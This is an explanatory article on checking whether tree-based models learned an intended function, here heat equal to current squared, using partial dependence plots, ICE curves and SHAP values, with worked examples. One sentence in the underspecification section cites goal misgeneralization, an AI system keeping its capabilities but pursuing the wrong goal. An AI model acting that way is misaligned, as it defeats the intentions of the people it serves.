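# Using SHAP values and partial dependence plots to check whether a tree-based model has learned the intended functional relationship

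## Tree models, intended functions and the reasoning behind the check

Partial dependence plots and SHAP values describe how a machine-learning model's predictions depend on its inputs. A partial dependence (PD) plot shows the model's average prediction as one input takes a series of chosen values. For a single prediction, a formula from game theory divides the difference from the average prediction among the inputs, and each input's share is its SHAP value. Practitioners often use these tools to rank inputs or explain single predictions, but they can also use them to check what a model has learned. For example, someone who expects the output to grow with the square of an input can plot the model's partial dependence, or its SHAP values, against that input and look for a parabola.

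A one-ohm resistor carrying a current of x amperes gives off x² watts of heat, whichever way the current flows. An engineer who trains a model on measured currents and heat would like the model to reproduce that law. A parabolic plot with its lowest point at zero current seems like good evidence that it does, though how good depends on the plots and the kind of model. The kind of model matters because those made of decision trees usually approximate a parabola with a series of flat steps.

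### Trees, forests and boosting

The training data form a table in which each row is one case, here one measurement of the circuit. Each input column is a feature, written x1, x2 and so on, and another column holds the target, the number to predict. A decision tree turns a row into a prediction through a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether x1 is at most 0.7 and, if so, whether x2 is at most 3. Every chain ends in a leaf, and all rows that reach the same leaf get the same prediction. Under the usual squared-error criterion, that prediction is the mean target of the training rows in the leaf. *Decision Trees*, a chapter in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, therefore describes a tree as a piecewise constant approximation, which looks like a staircase when plotted against a single feature.

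To grow a tree, the training algorithm starts with all rows in one group. It searches every feature and threshold for the split that makes the targets within the two new groups as alike as possible, then splits each new group the same way until it reaches a limit on depth or on the number of rows in a leaf. The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best immediate split without considering later ones, because finding the best whole tree is computationally infeasible. Single trees are also unstable. A small change in the data can produce a completely different tree, according to the scikit-learn documentation.

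In practice, people combine many trees. A random forest grows each tree on a bootstrap sample (training rows drawn with replacement) and may consider only a random subset of the features at each split. The trees are deep and individually overfit, but averaging their predictions partly cancels their errors. Gradient boosting adds shallow trees in sequence. It starts from a constant, usually the mean of the target, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output (the learning rate) to the running prediction, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular implementations. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* points out that random forests and boosted trees are the same kind of model, a sum of trees, and differ only in how they are trained.

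According to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, a tree of depth h in a boosted model can capture interactions among at most h features. With depth one, each tree uses a single feature, so the model is a sum of one-feature curves. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) proves that when a feature enters a boosted model in this additive way, its SHAP plot and PD plot are the same curve up to a vertical shift.

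Tree ensembles long dominated prediction on tabular data, and they are still competitive. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and a pretrained tabular foundation model on 3,030 datasets, all with standard settings. The foundation model was run on only 1,815 of these because it cannot handle very large datasets. No family of models was generally the best.

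### What a low test error leaves open

The intended function is the relationship the builder wants the model to learn, here heat = current squared. The learned function is the mapping from inputs to predictions that the trained model computes. Builders usually compare the two indirectly, by measuring the model's error on rows held back from training.

A low test error shows that the learned function is close to the target on average, over rows from the same source as the training data. Suppose the engineer's table has two current columns, from two ammeters in the same wire, and the readings agree to three decimals. Then x1², x2² and x1 times x2 fit the data equally well. A tree ensemble can split on either column or both, and testing on held-out rows won't show which it did. If the second ammeter later fails and reads zero, a model that computes x1² will still be right, but one that computes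 x2² will predict no heat at any current.

Machine-learning researchers call this condition underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training pipeline as underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. The paper gives examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics in which such predictors behave very differently once in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures the degree of underspecification using the largest set of models a method could return that all fit the training and validation data to within a small tolerance but give different predictions on data from elsewhere. The degree is the volume of that set as a fraction of the volume of all the models the method could return. The 2020 paper associates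 the problem with deep learning in particular, but neither definition depends on neural networks, and the two ammeters produce underspecification in a tree ensemble with two features. AI safety researchers call the corresponding failure in goals "goal misgeneralization", which Shah, Krakovna and colleagues define in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022) as a failure in which a system keeps its capabilities in new circumstances but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

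So the engineer has a reason to look at the learned function itself, and the obvious way is to plot it against a feature. What should the plot look like if training went well?

### A staircase in place of a parabola

Let the current x be uniform on the range from −1 to 1 and the target be exactly y = x², with no noise. The mean of y is 1/3 and its variance is 4/45, or about 0.089. The best first split is the one that removes the most variance. Klusowski (2019), in *Analyzing CART*, a theoretical study of the standard tree-growing algorithm, works with a convenient form of that quantity:

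variance removed = (share of rows on the left) × (share on the right) × (difference between the two means)²

*On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART* (2026) uses the same formula and interprets it as the reduction in error from a split. This is the reduction in training error when the formula is computed on the training rows, and in expected test error when it is computed for the whole population.

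A split at c puts a share (1 + c)/2 of the rows on the left and (1 − c)/2 on the right. The mean of x² is (1 − c + c²)/3 on the left and (1 + c + c²)/3 on the right, so the means differ by 2c/3. The product of the shares is (1 − c²)/4, and multiplying it by 4c²/9 gives

variance removed = c²(1 − c²)/9.

At c = 0 the formula equals zero. A person would naturally divide the parabola at its lowest point, but the two halves have the same mean, so that split does not reduce the variance. The formula peaks where c² = 1/2, at c of about plus or minus 0.71, and there it equals 1/36, which is 31% of the variance. A tree with one split at 0.71 amperes predicts 0.26 watts for every current up to that value and 0.74 watts above it, as if only a strong current in one direction produced more heat in the resistor.

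The same calculation on the larger of the two groups puts the next threshold near −0.65. The tree now has three leaves, with predictions of about 0.69, 0.15 and 0.74, and captures 76% of the variance. It is slightly lopsided, although the law is symmetric, because one arm was split first. Four leaves of equal width would predict 0.583, 0.083, 0.083 and 0.583 and capture only 70%. The greedy tree does better with three because it cuts the steep arms and leaves one broad step across the flat bottom. In Klusowski's analysis, this is a general feature of the algorithm, which splits finely where the response changes and coarsely where it hardly does. On the range from 0 to 1, the best first split is at 0.64 for x² and near 0.89 for x¹⁰, which is almost flat until it rises steeply near 1.

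More leaves bring the staircase closer to the parabola, and quickly. With leaves of equal width:

| Leaves | Variance captured | Prediction in the outermost leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0.333 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.583 |
| 8 | 92% | 0.771 |
| 16 | 98% | 0.880 |
| 32 | 99.5% | 0.939 |

Each doubling cuts the remaining error to about a quarter. An ensemble reduces the error by combining many trees. The trees in a forest split at slightly different thresholds, so their average is a step function with many small steps. In boosting with one-split trees and a learning rate of 0.1, the first tree changes the predictions from 0.333 everywhere to 0.326 below 0.71 and 0.374 above it. The largest remaining gain is then near −0.7, so the second tree splits there. The steps never disappear, because a sum of finitely many step functions is also a step function. Scikit-learn's histogram-based boosting also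 sets a fixed limit on the number of steps along each feature, because it first sorts the feature's values into bins, typically 256, and the prediction can change only at the bin edges.

Greedy training may not find a function even when trees can represent it. For the parabola, the useless split at zero does no harm because other thresholds reduce the variance. Klusowski gives a function of two features, x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 with both uniform between 0 and 1, for which no first split on either feature reduces the variance at all. Its average over x2 is 1/2 at every x1, and its average over x1 is 1/2 at every x2. After a forced split of x1 at 0.5, the target rises with x2 in one half and falls with x2 in the other, and every later split is easy to find. An algorithm that splits only when there is a gain may never make that first split. XGBoost's tutorial describes such cases as a limitation of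 adding one split at a time. In real data, chance differences between rows will usually break the tie, but the position of the first threshold is then close to arbitrary.

The outermost leaf extends without limit beyond the training range, and *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (2022) describes how the tree keeps predicting that leaf's constant however far away the new point lies. At 2 amperes the resistor gives off 4 watts, but the tree with four equal leaves predicts 0.583. The last column of the table shows that adding leaves does not fix this, because the prediction at 2 amperes only rises towards 1. Forests and boosted ensembles have the same defect, since every tree in them is constant beyond its own last threshold.

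Some tree models do not use constant leaves. *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023) fits straight lines inside the leaves. These could in principle continue upward past the data, but when a new value of a feature lies outside the range on which a node was trained, the method truncates the prediction to the range it had in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) places a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of curves, in each leaf. Its predictions can follow a local trend for a while with growing uncertainty, but far from the data they drift to a value fixed in advance. The growing uncertainty makes them less misleading than a constant given with high confidence, but they still do not follow a square law. A plot over the training range would not show which of these behaviours occurs at 2 amperes.

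### The linear simulation

*Fitting a Linear Simulation with XGBoost*, a small experiment published by the developers of SHAP, shows the same effects in a realistic ensemble. The data have 10,000 rows and ten features, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The target is a weighted sum of the features, with random weights and no noise, so the intended function is a straight line in every feature. The first model is XGBoost with trees of depth one, a learning rate of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds of boosting. Its root mean squared error on validation rows falls from 2.18 to 0.137, which leaves less than half a percent of the target's variance unexplained.

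This is an excellent model by the usual standard, but the plot of SHAP values for its strongest feature is straight only in the middle of the range and flattens at both ends. The plots for the other features also flatten at the ends. For features with small weights, the curve varies more and looks like a series of steps. According to the notebook, the SHAP values in such a plot are correct and "the model did not learn a smooth line". The steps are part of the learned function, so a plotting method that smoothed them out would misrepresent the model.

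SHAP's developers attribute the flat tails to a bias of boosted trees towards flat regions. The formula for the variance a split removes shows this bias. For a linear effect of a normally distributed feature, a first split at the median removes 64% of the variance that the feature causes. A split two standard deviations out removes 13%, and one at three standard deviations removes 1.5%, because so few rows lie beyond it. Boosting therefore splits near the centre first, and the last few rows on either side share a leaf for many rounds. In this run, the validation error was still falling when training reached its limit of 10,000 rounds.

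A parabola is steepest at its ends. If the feature is normally distributed, or has any other distribution with thin tails, the ensemble also has the fewest rows there, so the learned curve will tend to level off. An engineer who sees this flattening cannot tell from the plot whether heating really saturates at high currents or the trees had too little data there. More measurements at high currents would settle the question.

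The notebook's developers also train a second model, which they describe as having depth 3, although the code leaves the depth at XGBoost's default. Under its plot, they write that it fits the linear function "much better", but its printed validation error is 0.215, against 0.137 for the first model. Both observations may be sound, since the plot shows only the strongest feature and the error reflects all ten. A reader who had only the plot, with its straighter curve, would have picked the model with the worse overall fit.

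### The check as an argument

Scientists already use plots of this kind to decide what a model has learned. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026) uses a type of random forest to model the unwanted background signal in images from a camera on the Hubble Space Telescope. It examines SHAP dependence plots, in which each point shows one row's SHAP value against its feature value, for conditions such as the altitude of the Sun. The paper treats any trend with considerable scatter around it as suspect, however clear the trend looks, because the scatter indicates that the model has no stable relationship there. It also reports that scatter is often worst at the two ends of a feature's range. The rule is a sensible filter for weak results, but a trend with little scatter can be stable and still wrong, and some scatter comes from interactions between features that the model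 has learned correctly.

When the plotted curve has the shape of the intended function, the analyst concludes that the model computes that function and will continue to do so on new inputs. This inference depends on five premises.

1. The plotted numbers are the quantity they are said to be. For PD this is mostly a matter of correct averaging. SHAP values depend on a rule for what the model predicts when only some features are known, and different programs, or different settings of one program, apply different rules. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) tests such numbers by simulation. It computes a target from the known function X1 + X2² + X1·X2 + X3·X5, trains forests and boosted trees, and sets their SHAP values beside those that follow from the true function. Even there a gap can come either from the SHAP algorithm or from the trained model, and with real data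 nobody has the second set of values.

2. A one-feature curve describes how individual predictions respond. Klusowski's function x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 breaks this premise completely. Its average is 1/2 at every x1, a flat line, while the value for a row with x2 = 0 climbs from 0 to 1 as x1 does, and the value for a row with x2 = 1 falls from 1 to 0.

3. The averages are taken over inputs like the training data. With two ammeters in one wire, a PD plot sets the first reading to −1 and keeps the second at, say, 0.9. No circuit produces that pair. The model returns a number for it all the same, from whichever leaves the pair happens to reach, and the number goes into the curve.

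4. The match is closer than chance, retraining or a rival shape would give. Trees are unstable, so a second model trained on a fresh sample may have a visibly different curve. A coarse staircase with a low middle and two high sides also resembles the absolute value of x, or any number of other valleys, about as well as it resembles x².

5. Agreement on the inputs examined carries over to those the model will meet. Suppose the first four premises hold without reservation and the curve is a parabola to the third decimal between −1 and 1. If the next power supply delivers 2 amperes, the prediction will be about 1 watt and the resistor will give off 4.

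Evidence for one premise seldom supports another. Retraining the model twenty times and getting the same curve each time supports the fourth premise but not the third, because all twenty curves may average over the same impossible pairs of readings. A mismatch with the intended function also isn't always a reason to reject the model. In the SHAP simulation, the tails flatten even though the relationship is linear, but the discrepancy is confined to the few rows at the edges, and XGBoost still explains more than 99% of the variance.

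## Partial dependence plots

A boosted model of several hundred trees has no formula that a person could usefully read. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, the paper that introduced gradient boosting, therefore also proposed a way to draw such a model one or two features at a time. Write f for the learned function and p for the number of features. The partial dependence of f on x1 is

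PD(x1) = E[ f(x1, X2, …, Xp) ],

where E stands for the average and the capital letters mark features that vary as they do in the population while x1 stays fixed. The other features keep their relationships with one another, but the average ignores which of their values usually occur together with this value of x1. Since the population distribution is unknown, Friedman estimates the average from n rows of data:

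PD(x1) ≈ (1/n) × the sum over rows i of f(x1, other features of row i).

A partial dependence plot for a feature x1 averages the model's predictions over background data, usually the training set. *pdp: An R Package for Constructing Partial Dependence Plots* (Greenwell, 2017) describes the procedure. It copies the data, sets the whole x1 column to one value, runs the model on the copy and averages the predictions. It repeats this for each value of x1, then plots the averages against the values. With 10,000 rows and 100 values, this takes a million predictions, although many tree models allow a faster calculation that uses the structure of the trees.

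### The calculation on five rows

Suppose a second component beside the engineer's resistor also warms the heat sensor. Let x2 be its contribution in watts minus its average contribution, so x2 averages zero and is sometimes negative. The intended function is now x1² + x2. To keep the jumps in a tree model's predictions from complicating the arithmetic, assume the model has learned this function exactly. The background data have five rows, and the last five columns of the table show the model's predictions for each row with x1 set to the value at the top of the column.

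| Row | Own x1 | x2 | x1 = −1 | x1 = −0.5 | x1 = 0 | x1 = 0.5 | x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.40 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.40 | −0.35 | −0.60 | −0.35 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.30 |
| Average | | | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

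The averages in the bottom row are the partial dependence, and they equal x1² exactly. This works for any additive function, g(x1) + h(other features). Within each column, g(x1) is the same in every row, so averaging doesn't change it. The average of h is the same in every column because every column uses the same rows. The curve is therefore g(x1) plus a constant. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Interpretation* that this holds however strongly the features depend on one another. A small or unrepresentative background sample can shift the curve but doesn't change its shape.

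If x2 had averaged 5 watts, the plot would have shown x1² + 5. The height of a PD curve depends on the other features, and Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, advises readers to look at the changes along the curve rather than its overall level. Some software packages shift the curve so that it averages zero over the data, which turns the five values above into 0.5, −0.25, −0.5, −0.25 and 0.5. The −0.5 at zero current results from this shift and is not a prediction of negative heat. The engineer has to shift the expected parabola in the same way before comparing it with the curve.

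When the function is a product, g(x1) times h(other features), the partial dependence curve keeps the shape of g, but its steepness depends on the average of h over the background data. If that average is zero, the curve is flat. If x2 were instead the resistance in ohms, the law would be heat = x2·x1², and background data with an average resistance of 2 ohms would give the curve 2·x1². For functions that are neither sums nor products of this kind, even the shape can depend on the background data. Liu and colleagues work out the case x1² + x1·x2, whose partial dependence on x1 is x1² plus x1 times the average of x2. The curve's lowest point is at x1 = 0 when that average is 0 and at x1 = −0.5 when it is 1, although the model is the same.

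A tree ensemble's partial dependence plot also has steps, which are visible in Friedman's plots of a boosted model. He noted that boosting places no explicit smoothness constraint on the result, and took the generally smooth trends in those plots as a sign that the target was smooth too. This inference is reasonable up to a point, because little in the method forces neighbouring steps to follow a curve unless the data do.

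### One curve for each row

Each of the five numbered rows in the table is a curve showing how the prediction for that row would change with x1 if its x2 stayed the same. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) named these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves and proposed plotting them all together. The PD curve is their average. Friedman had already suggested drawing such curves for a few randomly chosen rows to check how well the average represents them.

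For an additive function, the ICE curves are parallel. In the table, row 1 is 1 watt above row 4 at every current because their values of x2 differ by 1. Curves with different shapes mean that the model contains an interaction, meaning the effect of x1 depends on another feature. Crossing curves are the clearest case, since parallel curves never cross. For x1² + x1·x2, the curve for a row with x2 = 1 is lowest at x1 = −0.5, the curve for a row with x2 = −1 is lowest at x1 = 0.5, and the two cross at x1 = 0. Curves can also differ in shape without crossing. For example, the heat curves of a 1-ohm and a 3-ohm resistor touch at zero current and spread apart on both sides.

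Goldstein and colleagues tried the method on almost the same quadratic as the one in the table. They drew 1,000 rows with x1 and x2 uniform between −1 and 1, set the target to x1² + x2 plus random noise, and fitted a smooth additive model with an added interaction term. The ICE curves for x1 were parabolas of similar shape at different heights, so the model had made little use of the interaction term. The PD plot alone could not have shown this, because it would look the same if the individual curves had different shapes that averaged to a parabola. In a tree ensemble, the curves are exactly parallel if every tree has a single split. Deeper trees usually pick up small accidental interactions, so even when the target is additive, the curves are likely to be step-shaped and only roughly parallel.

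When the curves start at very different heights, differences in shape are hard to see. Centred ICE curves remove the differences in height by subtracting each curve's value at one chosen point from the whole curve. If that point is x1 = −1, all five curves in the table become identical, with values 0, −0.75, −1, −0.75, 0. In a random forest that Goldstein and colleagues trained on Boston house prices, the PD curve for the age of the homes was largely flat. After centring, some curves rose with age and others fell, and the differences between them reached about 14% of the range of prices.

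They recommend the smallest or largest observed value as the common point, and scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* also describes centring at the first value on the horizontal axis. For a square law, zero is more convenient, because every centred curve should then be x1² itself. Centring there also avoids making the curves meet at the edge of the data, where a tree ensemble is often least accurate and an error in the outermost leaf would shift the rest of the curve.

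### Grid, axes and tick marks

A PD plot shows the model's average prediction only at chosen values of x1, the grid points, and the plotting program usually joins these points with straight lines. If the grid points are only −1, 0 and 1, the parabola appears as a V, the graph of the absolute value of x1. A coarse grid also makes sudden jumps in the model's predictions look like gradual slopes. Some programs can also draw a smoothed curve over the points, and this curve looks more like the intended function than the model's predictions do.

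By default, scikit-learn's *partial_dependence* function uses 100 equally spaced points between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the feature. For a current spread evenly from −1 to 1 amperes, the curve stops at ±0.9, where the parabola has reached 0.81, so the plot omits little. But for a normally distributed feature, it stops 1.64 standard deviations from the mean and leaves out the outer tails, where boosted trees tend to flatten. The SHAP developers' linear simulation used such features, and a default PD plot of their model would have looked straighter than the model is. An analyst can widen the percentiles to 0 and 100 or supply the grid values directly.

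Greenwell's package also accepts a grid of the user's choice, such as quantiles, which divide the rows into groups of equal size. The grid points are then closest together where the data are densest. For a parabola in a normally distributed feature, this puts many points along the flat bottom and few on the arms. Suppose the last two points are the 90th percentile, at 1.28, and the largest value in the data, at 3. The straight line between them passes through 4.7 at x1 = 2, where the parabola is at 4. Equally spaced points are better for judging a shape, as long as the plot also shows where the data lie.

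Partial dependence plots usually show how the data are distributed with tick marks along the feature's axis at the deciles, the nine values that cut the data into ten equal groups. Friedman used them in 2001, and scikit-learn draws them by default. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, shows why they matter with a random forest that predicts bicycle rentals. The curve for wind speed stops falling between 25 and 35 km/h. The training data contain few days with such strong wind, so the forest probably could not learn what happens on them, and the flat curve may not mean that cyclists are indifferent to whether a strong wind gets stronger.

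Deciles describe one feature at a time. Goldstein and colleagues instead mark each ICE curve with a dot at the row's actual value of x1. Of the 25 predictions in the five-row table, only the five on the diagonal are for rows in the data. The other 20 are for combinations of current and background heat that the table does not contain, and some of these may be impossible.

The scale of the vertical axis also affects how a plot looks. If the plotting program fits the axis to each curve, 0.01·x1² fills the frame just as x1² does, and a trivial effect looks large. By default, scikit-learn's *PartialDependenceDisplay* gives all one-feature plots the same vertical limits, so a correct 1-watt parabola looks flat next to a feature that moves the prediction by 100 watts. Reading a few values off the curve avoids both problems. The curve should rise by 1 watt between 0 and 1 ampere, and by 0.25 watts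 between 0 and 0.5 amperes, where an absolute-value function would rise by 0.5 watts.

### Probability and log-odds

For a classifier there is a further choice. Suppose the engineer trains a model to predict whether a safety switch will cut the circuit at a given current. Boosted classifiers add up their trees on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability, and convert the sum to a probability at the end. If the log-odds are 4x² − 2, the conversion gives:

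| x | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 14 | above 0.99999 |

Between x = 1 and x = 2 the log-odds rise by 12, three times as much as between 0 and 1, but the probability rises by only 0.12 because it cannot exceed 1. On the probability scale, a model that has learned the parabola perfectly therefore produces a valley whose sides level off. This looks much like the flattening that thin data cause in a tree ensemble, but more data would not remove it. Plotting the log-odds distinguishes the two cases. If the curve still levels off on that scale, the trees are the cause. Conversely, if the intended function is a probability that grows as x², its log-odds are not a parabola, and the check has to use the probability scale.

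With more than one feature, the engineer cannot convert a finished plot between log-odds and probabilities. Suppose the log-odds are 4·x1² − 2 + x2, with x2 equal to 3 in half the rows and −3 in the rest. Averaged as log-odds, the curve rises from −2 at x1 = 0 to 2 at x1 = 1, as it should for an additive function. Averaged as probabilities, it rises from 0.37 to 0.63. Converting those two averages back to log-odds gives a rise of 1.1 instead of 4. The ICE curves also aren't parallel on the probability scale, even though x1 and x2 do not interact in the log-odds.

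Software defaults make it easy to get the wrong scale without noticing. According to Greenwell, PD plots for classifiers traditionally use a scale similar to log-odds, the logarithm of the class's probability minus the average of the log probabilities of all classes. With two classes this is half the log-odds, so 4x² − 2 appears as 2x² − 1. In scikit-learn, the fast tree method always averages the model's raw score, which for a boosted classifier with two classes is normally the log-odds, while the slower general method uses probabilities when the model provides them. The fast method is the default for boosted classifiers, but it cannot produce ICE curves. Plotting only the average therefore normally gives log-odds, while requesting ICE curves for the same model gives probabilities, unless the code specifies a scale.

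### Setting a value and selecting rows

People sometimes confuse partial dependence with a simpler average, which we will call the conditional average. Instead of setting x1 to 0.3 in every row, it uses only the rows in which x1 is already close to 0.3 and averages the model's predictions for them. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, calls the resulting curve an M plot, short for marginal plot, and warns that some software uses "marginal plot" for partial dependence.

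Apley compares partial dependence with the conditional average on 200 rows in which x2 is nearly equal to x1. At x1 = 0.3, partial dependence averages over all 200 values of x2, across its full range, while the conditional average uses only rows in which x2 is also near 0.3. If the features are independent, the two methods give the same curve. Otherwise, the conditional average also includes the effects of other features that change with x1. Liu and colleagues take the function x1 + x2 and let x2 rise by β on average for each unit of x1. The partial dependence on x1 is x1, up to a constant, while the conditional average has slope 1 + β. Similarly, if x2 rises one for one with x1 and both average zero, the conditional average of x1² + x2 is x1² + x1, a parabola with its lowest point at x1 = −0.5.

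This is the same distortion that statisticians know from regressions that omit a relevant variable, and Friedman rejected the conditional average for that reason. Grömping knows of no scientific recommendation in its favour. For checking a learned function it has a more basic defect. Among rows with a given x1, an accurate model's predictions average to about the same value as the target itself, so every accurate model produces nearly the same curve. The two ammeters show what this means in practice. Their readings, x1 and x2, are almost identical, average zero and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and four different functions fit the data equally well:

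| Learned function | Partial dependence on x1 | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| x1² | x1² | x1² |
| x2² | flat at 1/3 | x1² |
| (x1² + x2²)/2 | x1²/2 + 1/6 | x1² |
| x1·x2 | flat at 0 | x1² |

The conditional average is a parabola even for x2², a model that never uses the first ammeter. Partial dependence distinguishes the four formulas by shape or steepness, except that x2² and x1·x2 differ only in level because the interaction cancels in the average. It can distinguish the others because it changes x1 while leaving x2 unchanged. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* describes the resulting curve as causal for the model, though not necessarily for the world. However, the average is taken largely over impossible pairs of readings. The four formulas have definite values for these pairs, but a tree ensemble has had no data from which to learn them.

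## SHAP values and SHAP dependence plots

Partial dependence averages predictions over many rows, while SHAP values divide the prediction for a single row among the features. The rule for dividing it comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together might share it.

### Sharing a payoff

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in the early 1950s. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as the player's expected marginal worth to a coalition (a group of cooperating players) formed at random. If players arrive one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the group's earnings, a player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders.

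One of Shapley's examples is a market for gloves, in which a pair is worth a dollar and an odd glove is worth nothing. Suppose two players each own a right-hand glove and a third owns a left-hand glove. The three can arrive in six orders. The owner of the left-hand glove adds a dollar in the four orders where someone else arrives first. Each owner of a right-hand glove adds a dollar in only one order, arriving second, right after the owner of the left-hand glove. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 of a dollar for the owner of the left-hand glove and 1/6 for each of the other two, which add up to the dollar that the three can earn together.

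### From players to features

When Shapley's rule is applied to a prediction, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use a small example to show why all the orders matter. A model returns 1 if x1 or x2 is 1, and 0 otherwise. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average prediction is 3/4. In the row being explained, both features are 1. Earlier methods hid one feature at a time and measured how the prediction changed. Hiding either feature here changes nothing, because the other is still 1, so both get a contribution of zero. With Shapley's rule, whichever feature becomes known first raises the expected prediction from 3/4 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in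 half the orders, so each gets 1/8.

This calculation needs a number for every set of known features. The value function v(S) supplies it: v(S) is the model's prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With every feature known, it equals the ordinary prediction, and with none known, it equals the average prediction. For a model with p features, the SHAP value of x1 is

φ1 = the sum, over all sets S that leave out x1, of w(S) × [v(S and x1) − v(S)],

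with w(S) = |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and ! denotes the factorial. The weight w(S) is the probability that exactly the features in S come before x1 in a random order. With three features, it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the other two features alone, and 1/3 for both together. With ten features there are 512 sets, and each additional feature doubles that number. General-purpose programs therefore estimate the sum from a sample, while TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree ensembles, uses the structure of the trees to avoid sampling.

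Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They also proved that, for a given value function, this formula is the only way to split a prediction into a sum of feature contributions that has three properties. Local accuracy means that the average prediction plus all of a row's SHAP values equals the prediction for that row. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a contribution of zero. Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other features are known, its SHAP value is at least as high in the first model.

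People often use "missingness" to mean that a feature that never changes v gets zero. This is a stronger property, which game theorists call the dummy property, and Shapley values have it too. For the engineer, local accuracy is the most useful of these properties because it puts SHAP values in the same units as the prediction, here watts. But the theorem takes v as given, so it doesn't help anyone choose v.

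### Two ways to leave a feature out

Most models cannot make a prediction from an arbitrary subset of their features, so v has to average over the unknown ones. The interventional value function draws the unknown features from the background data regardless of the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(known values, the other features as they vary in the background data) ].

The conditional value function draws them given the known ones, so it averages only over cases in which the known features have the values in question:

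v(S) = E[ f(X) | the features in S have their known values ].

When x1 is the only known feature, the interventional v is the partial dependence on x1, and the conditional v is the conditional average, which gave the same parabola for all four functions that fitted the two-ammeter data. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional version but assume independence to simplify the calculation, which turns it into the interventional one. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the interventional version is the right definition rather than an approximation, and researchers still disagree about which to prefer.

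*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates the difference with the model f = x1. The model never uses x2, so the interventional SHAP value of x2 is zero, but the conditional one can differ from zero if x2 is correlated with x1. Suppose the engineer's model computes x1² from the first ammeter and ignores the second, whose readings are practically identical. The interventional SHAP values are then x1² − 1/3 for x1 and zero for x2. In the conditional version, either reading is enough to work out the heat, so whichever feature comes first in the order gets the whole amount. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature (x1² − 1/3)/2, and the plot for the unused ammeter is a parabola of half the proper height. The engineer therefore has to know which value function the program used before comparing a SHAP plot with an expected curve.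 The examples below use the interventional one.

### The square law by hand

Take the model f = x1² + x2 again, now with both features independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The mean of x1² is 1/3 and the mean of x2 is 0, so the value function has four values:

| Known features | v |
|---|---|
| none | 1/3 |
| x1 | x1² |
| x2 | 1/3 + x2 |
| both | x1² + x2 |

If x1 comes first, it changes v from 1/3 to x1². If it comes second, it changes v from 1/3 + x2 to x1² + x2. Both changes equal x1² − 1/3, so that is the SHAP value of x1, whatever x2 is. The SHAP value of x2 is x2. For a row with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.4, the two values are −0.083 and 0.4. Adding them to the average prediction of 0.333 gives the model's prediction, 0.65.

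*Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) shows that in any additive model, where f is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's contribution is its own function minus that function's average. For a linear model, Lundberg and Lee's version of this result gives the contribution as the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, or β(x − mean(x)).

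### Reading a SHAP dependence plot

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced the SHAP dependence plot as an alternative to the partial dependence plot. It plots each row's SHAP value for x1 against the row's x1, so it needs no grid, and the points are sparse where the data are sparse. For the model x1² + x2, the points lie on a parabola that falls to −1/3 at x1 = 0 and reaches 2/3 at both ends of x1's range. In models with interactions involving x1, two rows with the same x1 can have different SHAP values for it, so the points scatter vertically.

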